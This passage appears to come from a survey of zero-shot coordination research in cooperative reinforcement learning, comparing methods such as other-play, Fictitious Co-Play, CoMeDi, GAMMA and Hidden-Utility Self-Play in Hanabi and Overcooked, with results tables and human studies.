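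The next table shows average Hanabi scores with three kinds of partner. The colour-hinting agent had learned to rely on colour hints, and the human proxy imitated games people had played online.

| Agent | Separately trained agents, same method | Colour-hinting agent | Human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
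| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 without any conventions, and it knows the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays. With the human proxy, most of the benefit of interpretation comes at level 2.

Agents at the higher levels treat actions as evidence, much as agents using inverse planning do. But they interpret every partner's actions according to the same policy, fixed before the game, whereas an agent using inverse planning tries to work out what its particular partner is doing.

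Off-belief learning also assumes that players take turns. In a game with simultaneous moves, such as Overcooked, the designer has to choose an order for the moves, and a different order can produce a different policy.

### Finding symmetries without a list

Other-play needs someone to specify the game's symmetries, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but harder in a large game whose structure nobody has fully described. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) have each agent discover the symmetries itself. The agent trains several self-play policies, searches for relabellings that turn good policies into other equally good ones, and uses those relabellings for other-play. The relabellings need not preserve every rule of the game, so they can cover more kinds of arbitrary convention than the colour symmetries do.

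In Hanabi, the learned relabellings gave an average cross-play score of 21.64, compared with 8.61 for the 120 colour symmetries and 4.02 for plain self-play. Other-play with the same colour symmetries had scored about 22 in earlier studies, so its success depends heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. In a harder version of Overcooked, where some information is hidden, the learned relabellings raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but cut the score with a familiar partner from 162 to 28.

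Plain self-play may also need less modification than it seemed to. Many training algorithms include a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove that in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries.

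One example is a game with three actions. If both players choose the first action or both choose the second, they earn 2. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. The third action guarantees 1 for both. Self-play agents settle on the first or second action and average 0 with strangers. With a large bonus for acting randomly, an agent can't count on its partner to commit to either of those actions, so it rates the third highest. After training, the agent stops acting randomly and always takes its highest-rated action.

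With a bonus larger than researchers usually use, plain self-play achieved higher cross-play scores in Hanabi than the earlier specialised methods. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make every run agree produced very poor play.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes self-play agents that work about as well with separately trained copies as with their own partners, and attributes this to another ordinary design choice, the way the game is represented to them. Both results suggest that some of the failures blamed on self-play came from particular ways of running it, though agents still need to be tested with strangers.

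Most of these cross-play tests use one team's code with different random seeds, whereas independent designers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tried 22 variants of other-play in Yokai and kept the 11 that scored well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one. These similar scores support the usual practice of varying only the seed, although all the variants shared a basic learning algorithm.

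### When more than one solution survives

Even when all of a game's symmetries are known, it may have more than one best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. They gain 1 in each round if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can guarantee a match in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

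Other-play rates the two plans equally. Players who share a plan match in the first round half the time, and whenever they do, they match again in the second, which gives an average total of 0.5. If one repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average is −0.5. Separate training runs can learn either plan, so agents from different runs may still fail to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for basic other-play in Hanabi.

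Muglich and colleagues point out that a third lever would help. Players who match in the first round can repeat their choice, and players who don't can both move to the lever that neither has pulled, so they always match in the second round. Off-belief learning doesn't find this solution and chooses at random.

Treutlein and colleagues also offer a remedy in which each designer trains several policies, scores them with a fixed formula that all the designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They prove that this is optimal for a formal version of the problem, but reject it as a general answer because their formula is a randomly initialised neural network. Agreeing on one in advance is the kind of arbitrary coordination that strangers can't rely on. A shared preference for simple plans would be more defensible, since it would favour repeating over switching, but some games have no natural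 tie-breaker of this kind. They propose that designers should be free to share broad ideas but not code, parameters or seeds, and admit that the boundary is vague.

Partners can also break ties during the game. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) use a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-play stops an agent from always picking green but gives it no other way to agree on a card with its partner. They add a signal that shows each agent where its partner's network is focusing its visual attention, and train the agents to focus on the same objects. This gave the highest cross-play scores in the card game, a foraging game and a version of Overcooked. An agent working with a person would need another source for that signal, such as eye tracking.

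### The labels people share

Relabelling also discards information that people find useful, such as their shared tendency to say "heads" rather than "tails". Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded such focal points when they defined the problem for other-play. This makes sense when two designers share no labels, but people usually share some.

Language models can use labels because they learned from human writing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on nine small coordination games, with mixed results. In a hint-guessing game that depends on what the labels mean, models that chose their own moves did as well as people and used the same strategies. In another game, programs written separately by different models coordinated almost perfectly by matching A with 1 and C with 2. Methods that ignore labels would have chosen a safer option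 with a lower reward.

In the cat-and-dog game, however, Gemini 3 Pro treated cat as the natural meaning of "light on", while GPT-5.2 treated dog as the natural meaning. The models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the barrier. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced the share of cases in which it removed the barrier from 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. Newer models and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

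Labels and payoffs can also favor different choices. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow on it, some models chose the first and others the second.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a shared written rule to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace. With this rule, the models consistently removed the barrier, but they were also too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention while playing. Off-belief learning has the same weakness, because it interprets the partner's past moves as though they were random. Such a rule is a sensible default for a first meeting, but an agent that keeps following it can't benefit from getting to know its partner.

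### A partner who wants something else

Other-play and off-belief learning assume that the partner is pursuing the same reward as the agent. In other-play, the simulated stranger has different labels but the same objective. Suppose onion soup earns more points, but the person wants tomato. Other-play can't simulate this partner, because it only relabels the game in ways that preserve the rewards, and swapping onions and tomatoes would change them.

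If both soups earn the same score and are otherwise interchangeable in the kitchen, swapping them is a symmetry. An other-play agent might then learn to follow a cook who starts with tomatoes. But it would have no reason to find out which soup a more accommodating cook preferred, since either would earn it the same reward.

Off-belief learning has a similar limit. When a partner puts tomatoes in the pot, a level-1 agent learns only that the pot contains tomatoes. Higher-level agents can infer what the partner knows, but they explain the partner's choices by the shared reward. A designer could include the person's taste in the hidden state and make the reward depend on it. The agent could then learn about that taste from the person's actions, but the task would be an assistance game, and the designer would again have to specify what people might want.

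### State blocking

A method from May 2026 leaves partners with habits of their own and trains the agent to cope with them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by penalising them for approaching certain situations, such as a particular position in the kitchen:

1. The method samples one or more situations from earlier games.
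2. It trains a partner to do the task while avoiding them. The penalty grows as the partner gets closer, so the partner learns another way to do the job.
3. It trains the main agent on the ordinary reward, sometimes with copies of itself and sometimes with these partners. The agent doesn't know what its partner is avoiding.

A partner that can't pick up a dish would be useless, so the method gradually learns to avoid blocking essential steps. It selects a situation to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV), where ΔV is the loss in expected score from doing so. β rises from 0 to 1 during training.

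Kang and colleagues compared state blocking with plain self-play and five methods that train with varied partners or environments. They used Overcooked and a task in which four agents must each go to a different destination, so there are 24 ways to assign the destinations. All the scores below are for agents from separate training runs.

| Task | Self-play | Best other method | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
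| Four destinations | 77 | 236 | 957 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

State blocking also scored highest in all five kitchens in a test with 40 people. However, Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment and did not compare it with other-play. Forkel and colleagues' results suggest that self-play with a larger randomness bonus might have been a stronger baseline.

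The method still involves some modelling of the partner, because the agent also learns to predict its partner's actions. Its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 142 without this prediction, and to 38 without the partners that avoid blocked situations.

These partners have something like preferences, since they take a longer route to avoid a particular spot. But the main agent earns reward only for completing the task, so it learns to work around a partner's preferences but has no incentive to satisfy them.

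## Training with many partners and many environments

State blocking belongs to a larger group of methods that let simulated partners keep their habits. Designers build a set of simulated partners, called a partner population, and train one agent as a best response to the whole set. The agent practises with so many kinds of partner that a stranger's habits should no longer disrupt its cooperation. In its pure form, this approach uses no recordings of people and no stated beliefs about what they want.

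### Fictitious Co-Play

Much of the later work starts from Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, in separate runs that differ only in their random seed. Keep three copies from each run: the untrained agent, the agent at the point where it earned half its final score, and the finished agent.
2. Freeze all 96 copies so that they stop learning. Train a new agent that plays each game with one of them, drawn at random.

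Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and copies from the same run differ in skill. The new agent has to do the adjusting because its partners can't. Its memory lets it respond to what its partner has done so far in the game. An older method, population play, let all the agents learn together, which pushed them towards playing the same way.

Strouse and colleagues left the less skilled copies out of training to test what those copies contribute. The table shows average soups delivered per game. The human proxy again imitates recorded play, and the mixed partners are self-play agents of varying skill and design that were not used in training.

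| Training partners | With human proxy | With mixed partners | With untrained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Without the early copies, the agent delivers less than half as many soups with the human proxy, probably because fully trained agents are always busy, whereas people often stand still. An agent that has practised with idle partners has learned to carry on without them. Increasing the number of training runs from four to 32 raised deliveries with the human proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 runs gave only 10.8.

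For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games in the five standard kitchens, with agents trained by different methods, in random order. Besides FCP, the methods included self-play, population play and training with a program that imitated people. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with FCP delivered the most soups on average (p < 0.001), and participants preferred FCP to each alternative. The preference over self-play was just as clear, but the preference over the agent trained with imitated humans only just met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). Scores did not fully predict preferences, since participants preferred the agent trained with imitated humans to population play even though the two delivered about the same number of soups.

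FCP may have succeeded partly because, like people, it used both pots fairly evenly in kitchens that had two. People used their favourite pot about 57 per cent of the time, and FCP used its favourite about 56 per cent. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, which is awkward when a partner has started filling the other.

The result is weaker evidence against using human data in general. The imitator learned from half of a set of five recorded games per kitchen, so FCP may have beaten a poor imitation of people. Strouse and colleagues also note that FCP needs a known, fixed reward and does not try to infer anyone's preferences.

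### Rewarding partners for being different

FCP leaves variety to chance, since several training runs may settle on the same habits. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, add a reward for variety. They first average the partners' policies, so that π̄(a | s) is the average probability of taking action a in situation s. They then measure variety by the entropy of that average:

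H(π̄) = −[sum over actions of π̄(a | s) log π̄(a | s)].

The entropy of the population's average policy, π̄, is zero if every partner always takes the same action, and highest if the population spreads its choices evenly. During training, a partner that takes action a receives the task reward plus −α log π̄(a | s), where α sets the size of the bonus. With natural logarithms, the bonus is 0.11α for an action the population takes 90 per cent of the time and 2.3α for one it takes 10 per cent of the time.

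Comparing partners two at a time would be more direct, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, and the usual measure of difference between two policies has no upper limit, which can destabilise training. Using the average policy avoids both problems but hides whether the partners differ from each other. If one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right, their average policy is half left and half right. Two partners who both turn at random have the same average, so they earn the same bonus even though neither has a convention for the agent to learn.

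Zhao and colleagues' recordings suggest that the bonus produces both kinds of variety. Pairs of cooks moved in step and followed similar routines without the bonus, but with it some passed plates in an unusual order and one dropped an onion in a random spot.

Zhao and colleagues' method also gives the agent more practice with partners that yield low scores. Otherwise, an agent that maximises its average score may do best by perfecting its play with easy partners and neglecting difficult ones. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing a partner is inversely proportional to the team's score with that partner. If there are two partners, and the team scores 200 with the first and 50 with the second, the agent plays 80 per cent of its games with the second. The working version uses the partners' ranks instead of their raw scores, because this is more stable.

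Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that an agent's average score with a population of partners can rise while it still fails with some of them. Their method, COLE, keeps adding new strategies and concentrates training on the combinations that work badly. In a study, 130 participants preferred COLE's agent to earlier ones on several measures, including how well they felt the team worked together.

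### Low cross-play, without sabotage

Partners can act differently while following the same strategy. For example, two teams may divide the cooking in the same way but walk different routes to the pot. A measure based on actions would treat these teams as distinct, even though a cook could switch teams without hurting performance. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) counts two conventions as different only if the team scores badly when each player follows a different one.

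Their method, CoMeDi, trains one convention at a time. Each new policy πₙ aims for a high score with its own copy and a low score with π*, the earlier policy that it works with best:

maximise J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π*).

In the earlier ring-shaped kitchen, partners earn the 10 points only if their directions match. If the first policy walks clockwise and α is 1, a second clockwise policy scores 10 − 10 = 0 and an anticlockwise one scores 10 − 0 = 10. Training therefore produces an anticlockwise policy rather than a slightly different clockwise route, which would also score 0.

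A policy can also lower its cross-play score by sabotage. Suppose a cook starts each game by putting a plate in an odd place. If its partner is a copy of itself, the partner picks up the plate and the two cook normally. Any other partner ignores the plate, and the cook then does nothing for the rest of the game. Sarkar and colleagues call this opening signal a handshake. The policy counts as new under the formula, but it may cook exactly as the first one does, and no person would play like this.

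CoMeDi discourages handshakes with a third kind of training game, called mixed-play. Each game begins with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, none of which count towards the score. At a random moment, the cook's partner becomes its own copy for the rest of the game, and scoring begins. A failed handshake no longer tells the cook that it should sabotage the game, because it may be about to need a good score from that very position. The full objective is

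J(πₙ, πₙ) − α J(πₙ, π*) + β J_M(πₙ, π*),

where J_M is the mixed-play score and β is its weight.

Sarkar and colleagues tested the safeguard in a game where two players move along a line of five spaces and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16 per cent of cross-play games, and the new policy averaged 1.62 out of a possible 2 when paired with a copy of itself. With β set to 0.5, neither player stepped off and the policy scored the full 2. With β set to 1, the safeguard was too strong, and the new policy matched the first one perfectly in 24 per cent of their games.

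To test the method with people, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions for Coordination Ring and trained an agent with a mixture of self-play and imitation of all eight. Twenty-five people each played with this agent and with three other agents.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Agent trained with partners that differ in their actions | 2.24 |
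| Self-play | 2.08 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |

CoMeDi clearly beat the other agents. Its lead over the expert human is less certain (p = 0.045). A ring-shaped kitchen is also where knowing several conventions should help most.

Sarkar and colleagues also examined which conventions people had followed. About half of the situations in their games fitted one convention more than the rest combined. Of the 25 people, 20 mostly matched the first convention (the ordinary self-play one), three matched the eighth and two matched the third. Nobody followed a single convention throughout. The self-play agent had never learned what to do when people departed from its convention, which helps explain why it did worst even though most people broadly shared that convention. However, these people were playing with the CoMeDi agent, so some may have picked up its habits.

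### Generating partners from a learned model

A population contains a fixed number of partners, and people may fall between them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, use a population to train a model that can produce new partners. Their method is called GAMMA:

1. Record many games between members of a population. Liang and colleagues used 100,000.
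2. Train an encoder, a network that summarises a player's behaviour in 16 numbers, written z. Train a decoder to predict the player's next action from z and the game so far.
3. Draw a new z at random before each training game, and let the decoder play as the partner that z describes.
4. Train the agent to earn as much as possible with these partners.

If one value of z describes a cook that passes onions over the counter and another describes a cook that carries them around it, a value in between may produce a cook that does some of each. Liang and colleagues also used human data. They ran a few dozen recorded human games through the encoder, averaged the resulting z values, and generated new partners from values near that average. They adjusted the decoder to fit the recordings as well.

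They tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a version of it with both onions and tomatoes, where the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives average scores with and without GAMMA as the source of partners.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | With GAMMA | Two-ingredient kitchen | With GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
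| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Imitated humans | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and human data | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain for the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit could be due to chance.

Liang and colleagues' results for human data disagree with those of Strouse and colleagues. An agent trained with imitated humans scored twice as much as FCP in Counter Circuit, and in the two-ingredient kitchen it beat every population that did not use GAMMA. Liang and colleagues describe this as contrary to past results. Their version of FCP used 24 partners instead of 96 and trained its agent for about a tenth as many steps, which may partly explain the difference. But training with imitated humans also beat training with the maximum-entropy population,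 a stronger competitor than FCP, once there were two recipes.

The evidence for combining both sources is more mixed. The combined agent scored highest in each kitchen, but in the two-ingredient kitchen its lead over the agent trained only with imitated humans was not significant (p = 0.426). Human data therefore seems most useful when a task can be done in many ways and a simulated population may not include the ones people choose.

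For example, CoMeDi scored low in the second kitchen because its population never learned to make tomato soup. An onion cook and a tomato cook who share a pot can spoil it beyond recovery. Mixed-play, which is meant to prevent sabotage, steers training away from partners that could leave each other in that position, so it also excluded this ordinary way to play. GAMMA couldn't restore it because the recorded games it learned from contained no tomato soups.

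Liang and colleagues also tried giving the agent an estimate of its partner's z during play, which would amount to an explicit partner model. The agent learned faster at first but got worse with more training, so they left the estimate out of the main experiments.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, question whether an agent needs varied partners at all. Their agent trains only by self-play, but in a different kitchen each time. If m is a kitchen, the method chooses π to

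maximise E[J(π, π; m)], with m drawn at random from a huge set.

The first test of this idea was a small game where two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different green squares. If the grid is fixed, self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", while a player from another training run may have learned the opposite. If the squares and starting points change every game, that rule no longer works. A player does better by watching where its partner is heading and taking the other square, which also works with strangers.

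With separately trained partners, the cross-environment agent scored 0.93 in the original grid, which it had never seen. A perfect partner would have scored about 0.96. When the players could use either a pair of green squares or a pair of pink ones, the agent's score in the fixed grid fell to 0.40, but it still beat FCP (0.25) and self-play (0.08), which had both trained in that grid. Varying the environment therefore removes some arbitrary rules but doesn't determine which of several good solutions a partner will choose.

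For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and scatters the pots, onions, plates and serving counters around them. It checks that the cooks can reach what they need and sometimes rotates the result. The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Jha and colleagues excluded the five originals from training.

They compared their agent with FCP and E3T, each trained in one standard kitchen at a time. E3T is self-play in which one player's moves are partly random and the agent also learns to predict its partner. FCP and E3T scored zero in 100 new kitchens, but this is weak evidence about how they handle unfamiliar partners, since both had learned where things were in a single kitchen. The five original kitchens provide better evidence, because the cross-environment agent achieved higher average cross-play scores there than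 FCP or E3T even though, unlike them, it had not trained in those kitchens.

Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with 80 people, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T. People still rated it the most enjoyable to work with, the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it collided with them less than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues observed that it was quick to get out of people's way, even when this meant scoring fewer points. It also went along with people who were playing badly, which would lower its score further.

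Neither E3T nor the cross-environment agent trained with a population, so these results count against the idea that a large set of partners is essential. They fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that much of the difficulty in cooperating with strangers comes from unfamiliar situations, because a new kitchen can create those just as a new partner can. But FCP was the only population method in the study, and it had scored far below maximum-entropy populations and GAMMA in Liang and colleagues' tests. E3T's random moves are also a simple form of partner variety.

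Jha and colleagues tried varying both kitchens and partners, but adding E3T's random partner moves cut the average cross-play score in the original kitchens from 131 to 28. The agent learned more slowly with both kinds of variation, and the researchers think it needed a larger network and more training. A later method, Cross Environment Co-Play, also combines the two.

Choosing the kitchens more carefully may also help. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a method that selects from 6,000 generated kitchens during training, using the team's scores to judge which would be most useful.

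### Partners that can adapt too

An agent trained with frozen partners learns to follow them. If a partner always walks anticlockwise and can't change, the agent's best response is to walk anticlockwise too, even if clockwise would be faster. But people can often change. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of two strangers who each speak several languages. If one of them always answers in whichever language they hear first, they may miss one that both speak better.

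Sriraman and colleagues' method has three levels:

1. Train a population by self-play and sort it into conventions, using cross-play scores to see which members work together.
2. Train a second set of partners, each as a best response to some of the conventions but not all. These partners can adapt, but only within limits.
3. Train the final agent with both sets.

The final agent cannot tell in advance which kind of partner it has, so it learns to try a better convention for a few steps and give up if the partner doesn't follow. In a game where two players score by choosing the same action out of eight, most other agents matched a fixed partner within one to three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent took three to six.

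The next table compares it with the best of the other methods Sriraman and colleagues tested, which included FCP, CoMeDi and maximum-entropy populations. Every convention in these tasks had a different value. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, but no method can reach 100 because many partners can't follow the best convention.

| Task | Fixed partners, best other method | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners, best other method | Adaptable partners, ConventionPlay |
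|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37 | 37 | 48 | 53 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56 | 61 | 54 | 66 |
| Building an object with tools | 44 | 45 | 14 | 54 |

The largest gain was in the building task. Agents that had learned only to follow tended to wait for their partners to commit to a method, and partners that had also learned to follow waited for them. Probing breaks this deadlock, but it wastes time with a partner that can't change. Sriraman and colleagues report that the loss is usually up to 5 per cent. It was somewhat larger in a version of the building task where only some conventions differed in value, where probing scored 74 and the best alternative scored 81.

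Sorting the population into conventions also makes it possible to give an agent equal practice with each one. Self-play produces some conventions much more often than others, so an agent trained on the raw population gets little practice with the rare ones. In a variant of the matching game, equal practice raised the score by up to 40 per cent.

These tests used only artificial partners, so they show that probing can work but not that people would welcome it. The agent also judges conventions by the task reward, so it may steer an accommodating person away from the soup they prefer.

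### What the variety has to cover

The best argument for this family of methods is that the agent can learn to adapt without anyone deciding in advance which clues matter. Bayesian Delegation needs a list of subtasks and a slow planner, whereas a trained agent only has to run its network. If its practice partners include novices and experts who circle in different directions, training can reward it for recognizing their skill and direction. Memory appears essential for this. When Jha and colleagues removed it, their agent failed to learn even the game with the green squares.

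The main drawback is that designers must generate useful variety before the agent meets anyone. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent that does well with every member of its population will also do fairly well with a person who behaves almost exactly like one of them. But that condition is hard to meet over a long game. Someone who departs from the nearest simulated partner on 1 per cent of moves will do so about four times in 400 steps, and any of those moves could lead to a situation the agent has never encountered.

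Covering the range of ways people play more closely takes a lot of compute. FCP's 32 partners each trained for a billion steps before the main agent began training. If people differed in only ten independent habits, with two versions of each, there would be 1,024 combinations. A generative model like GAMMA can fill in some of these with less compute, but it can't recover a recipe that is missing from its recorded games. A program that builds kitchens, like Jha and colleagues', can also fill in some with less compute, but it moves the pots and onions without changing what the cooks are trying to make.

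## Training with partners who want different things

In most training populations, the partners have different habits but the same goal. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), maximum-entropy populations and similar methods reward every partner for the team's score, so none prefers a soup that scores less. An intermediate approach gives some simulated partners goals other than the score. The agent still learns by practising with a population and has no separate component for inferring preferences.

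Yu and colleagues proposed this because an FCP agent that had practised only with onion cooks spoiled a partner's tomato soup in their Distant Tomato kitchen. Onion and tomato soup each earn 20 points there, and a mixture earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time but requires more walking, so onion soup is still the better way to score. Adding more partners with the same objective would therefore probably have produced more onion cooks.

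### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), uses no human data. It has five steps:

1. **List the events.** The designer lists things that can happen in the game, such as picking up an onion or putting a tomato in a pot. A partner's hidden reward is a weighted count of these events:

   R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m.

Here φ₁ is 1 if the first event happens when the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, and 0 otherwise. The weight w₁ is what the partner gains or loses from that event.
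2. **Draw random weights.** In Distant Tomato, putting a tomato in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10, and picking up an onion is worth −5, 0 or 5. The ordinary score has a weight of 0 or 1, so some partners gain nothing from finished orders.
3. **Train each partner with a teammate.** The partner maximises its hidden reward while the teammate maximises the task reward, Rₜ. They learn together until neither can gain much by changing alone.
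4. **Remove near-duplicates.** Different weights can produce the same behaviour. To compare two partners, HSP counts how often each event happens in their games, divides each count by the highest for any partner, and adds up the differences. Starting with one partner, it repeatedly adds to the pool the remaining partner that differs most from those already chosen.
5. **Train the final agent.** The agent plays with partners drawn at random from the pool and maximises E[J(π, π_w | Rₜ)], its expected task reward. Like FCP's agent, it has a memory.

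Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with hidden rewards and removed near-duplicates, leaving 18. They added 18 ordinary partners from a maximum-entropy population, which includes earlier, less skilled copies of its members. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agent trained with this mix averaged about 107 points with partners that imitated humans, compared with 97 when all its training partners had hidden rewards and 84 when the near-duplicates stayed in the pool. The varied partners made learning unstable unless the agent played hundreds of games in parallel.

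### Imitated, scripted and real cooks

HSP had little advantage when its partners were programs that imitated people. In three kitchens that offered only onions, it scored slightly higher than the other methods in one and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Yu and colleagues argue that these programs cover only a narrow part of how people play. Their recordings support this, since real players varied much more than the programs in how much of the cooking and delivering they did themselves.

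The researchers therefore hand-coded partners with strong preferences. The table compares HSP with the best of three other methods: FCP, a maximum-entropy population, and a method that rewards partners for producing different sequences of play.

| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | Best other method | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Keeps putting tomatoes in pots | 23 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato | Splits its time between adding tomatoes and delivering | 180 | 235 |
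| Many Orders | Keeps putting tomatoes in pots | 283 | 318 |
| Many Orders | Splits its time between adding tomatoes and delivering | 329 | 325 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on the counters | 57 | 79 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on the counters | 124 | 121 |

The first row shows that HSP fixes the original failure. None of the scripts was in the training pool, and their event counts differed from those of the pool's members more than the members' counts differed from each other. But the scripts produce events much like those on the designers' list, so the test favours HSP.

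Sixty volunteers then played, 12 in each of five kitchens. They first tried all four agents freely and ranked them by helpfulness. Next they played 24 games, aiming for the highest score they could get. The researchers slowed the agents down because people had disliked partners that left them little to do.

| Kitchen | Best other method, with people | HSP, with people |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 |
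| Coordination Ring | 188 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 136 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 324 | 383 |

People ranked HSP as the most helpful agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring. There they preferred the maximum-entropy agent, even though HSP was the only one that made way when the two cooks got stuck.

In Distant Tomato, HSP had the lowest average score of the four agents, but participants commonly described it as the best partner. It was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone had started with tomatoes, which it did 1.4 times per game. It also made about half as many wrong additions as the others. When people chose onions, it scored about the same as the other agents. Its average may have been lower because it let people make the slower tomato soup, whereas people with a less flexible partner gave up and cooked onions. The scores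 also varied a lot between games, so the gap may be partly chance.

The gain in Counter Circuit needs a different explanation, because that kitchen has only one recipe. HSP passed onions across the central counter more often than the other agents. Partners with odd goals leave objects in unusual places, so they may help mainly by exposing the agent to more situations. This would fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause much of the failure with strangers.

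### Accommodating a preference or serving it

The reward for HSP's final agent does not include its partner's hidden reward. The agent adds tomatoes to the pot of a partner who prefers them because the soup would otherwise be ruined. It accommodates the preference, treating it as a fact about how the partner will behave, rather than serving it, which would mean choosing an action because the partner will like the result.

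The two can lead to different choices. Suppose there is time to make six onion soups or four tomato soups, each worth 20 points. The person values a tomato soup at 10 and an onion soup at 4, as before. The agent must choose an ingredient and stick to it. The person either insists on tomatoes or goes along with the agent.

| | Points if agent uses onions | Points if agent uses tomatoes | Value to person if onions | Value to person if tomatoes |
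|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person insists on tomatoes | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Person goes along | 120 | 80 | 24 | 40 |

With someone who insists, both objectives favour tomatoes. With someone who goes along, an agent that maximises points chooses onions, although the person would be better off with tomatoes. The agent therefore does more for stubborn people than for polite ones with the same tastes. If it can't tell which kind of person it has met, and people insist with probability q, onions earn 120(1 − q) points on average and tomatoes earn 80, so it chooses tomatoes only when q is above one third.

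The training in Distant Tomato also encouraged the agent to help finish a partner's tomato soup but discouraged it from taking the initiative and starting one. Yu and colleagues gave it a bonus for fetching a tomato when a partly filled pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying a tomato, and a penalty for putting a tomato in an empty pot. Both shrank during training but never disappeared. Yu and colleagues describe these incentives as part of the training for all the methods, so they don't by themselves explain HSP's advantage.

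A designer could reward the final agent for satisfying its partner, since the designer drew the weights and knows what each simulated partner wants. The task would then be an assistance game with a fixed model of the human. But HSP's weights are meant to produce varied behaviour, and some reward a partner for ruining a soup. An agent that shared those rewards would learn to help ruin it. Lemma 5.1 doesn't solve this problem, because a reward that reproduces someone's behaviour need not reflect what that person wants. To serve people's preferences, the designer would have to choose weights that match what people might plausibly want.

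Yu and colleagues treat people's feedback as the fundamental measure of success, because someone with a preference may knowingly choose a lower-scoring strategy. But their training objective leaves out part of what they use to judge the result. Keeping the task reward can be reasonable when everyone has agreed to pursue the score.

Another option is to let people set the weights themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an agent that received its own weights for adding onions, plating soup and delivering it as input. In their second study, 116 people worked with three versions: one whose weights they could adjust, one whose weights they could see but not change, and one whose weights were hidden. At equal scores, they rated the adjustable version as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two. Compared with hidden weights, being able to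 adjust them raised these ratings by about as much as delivering one more soup.

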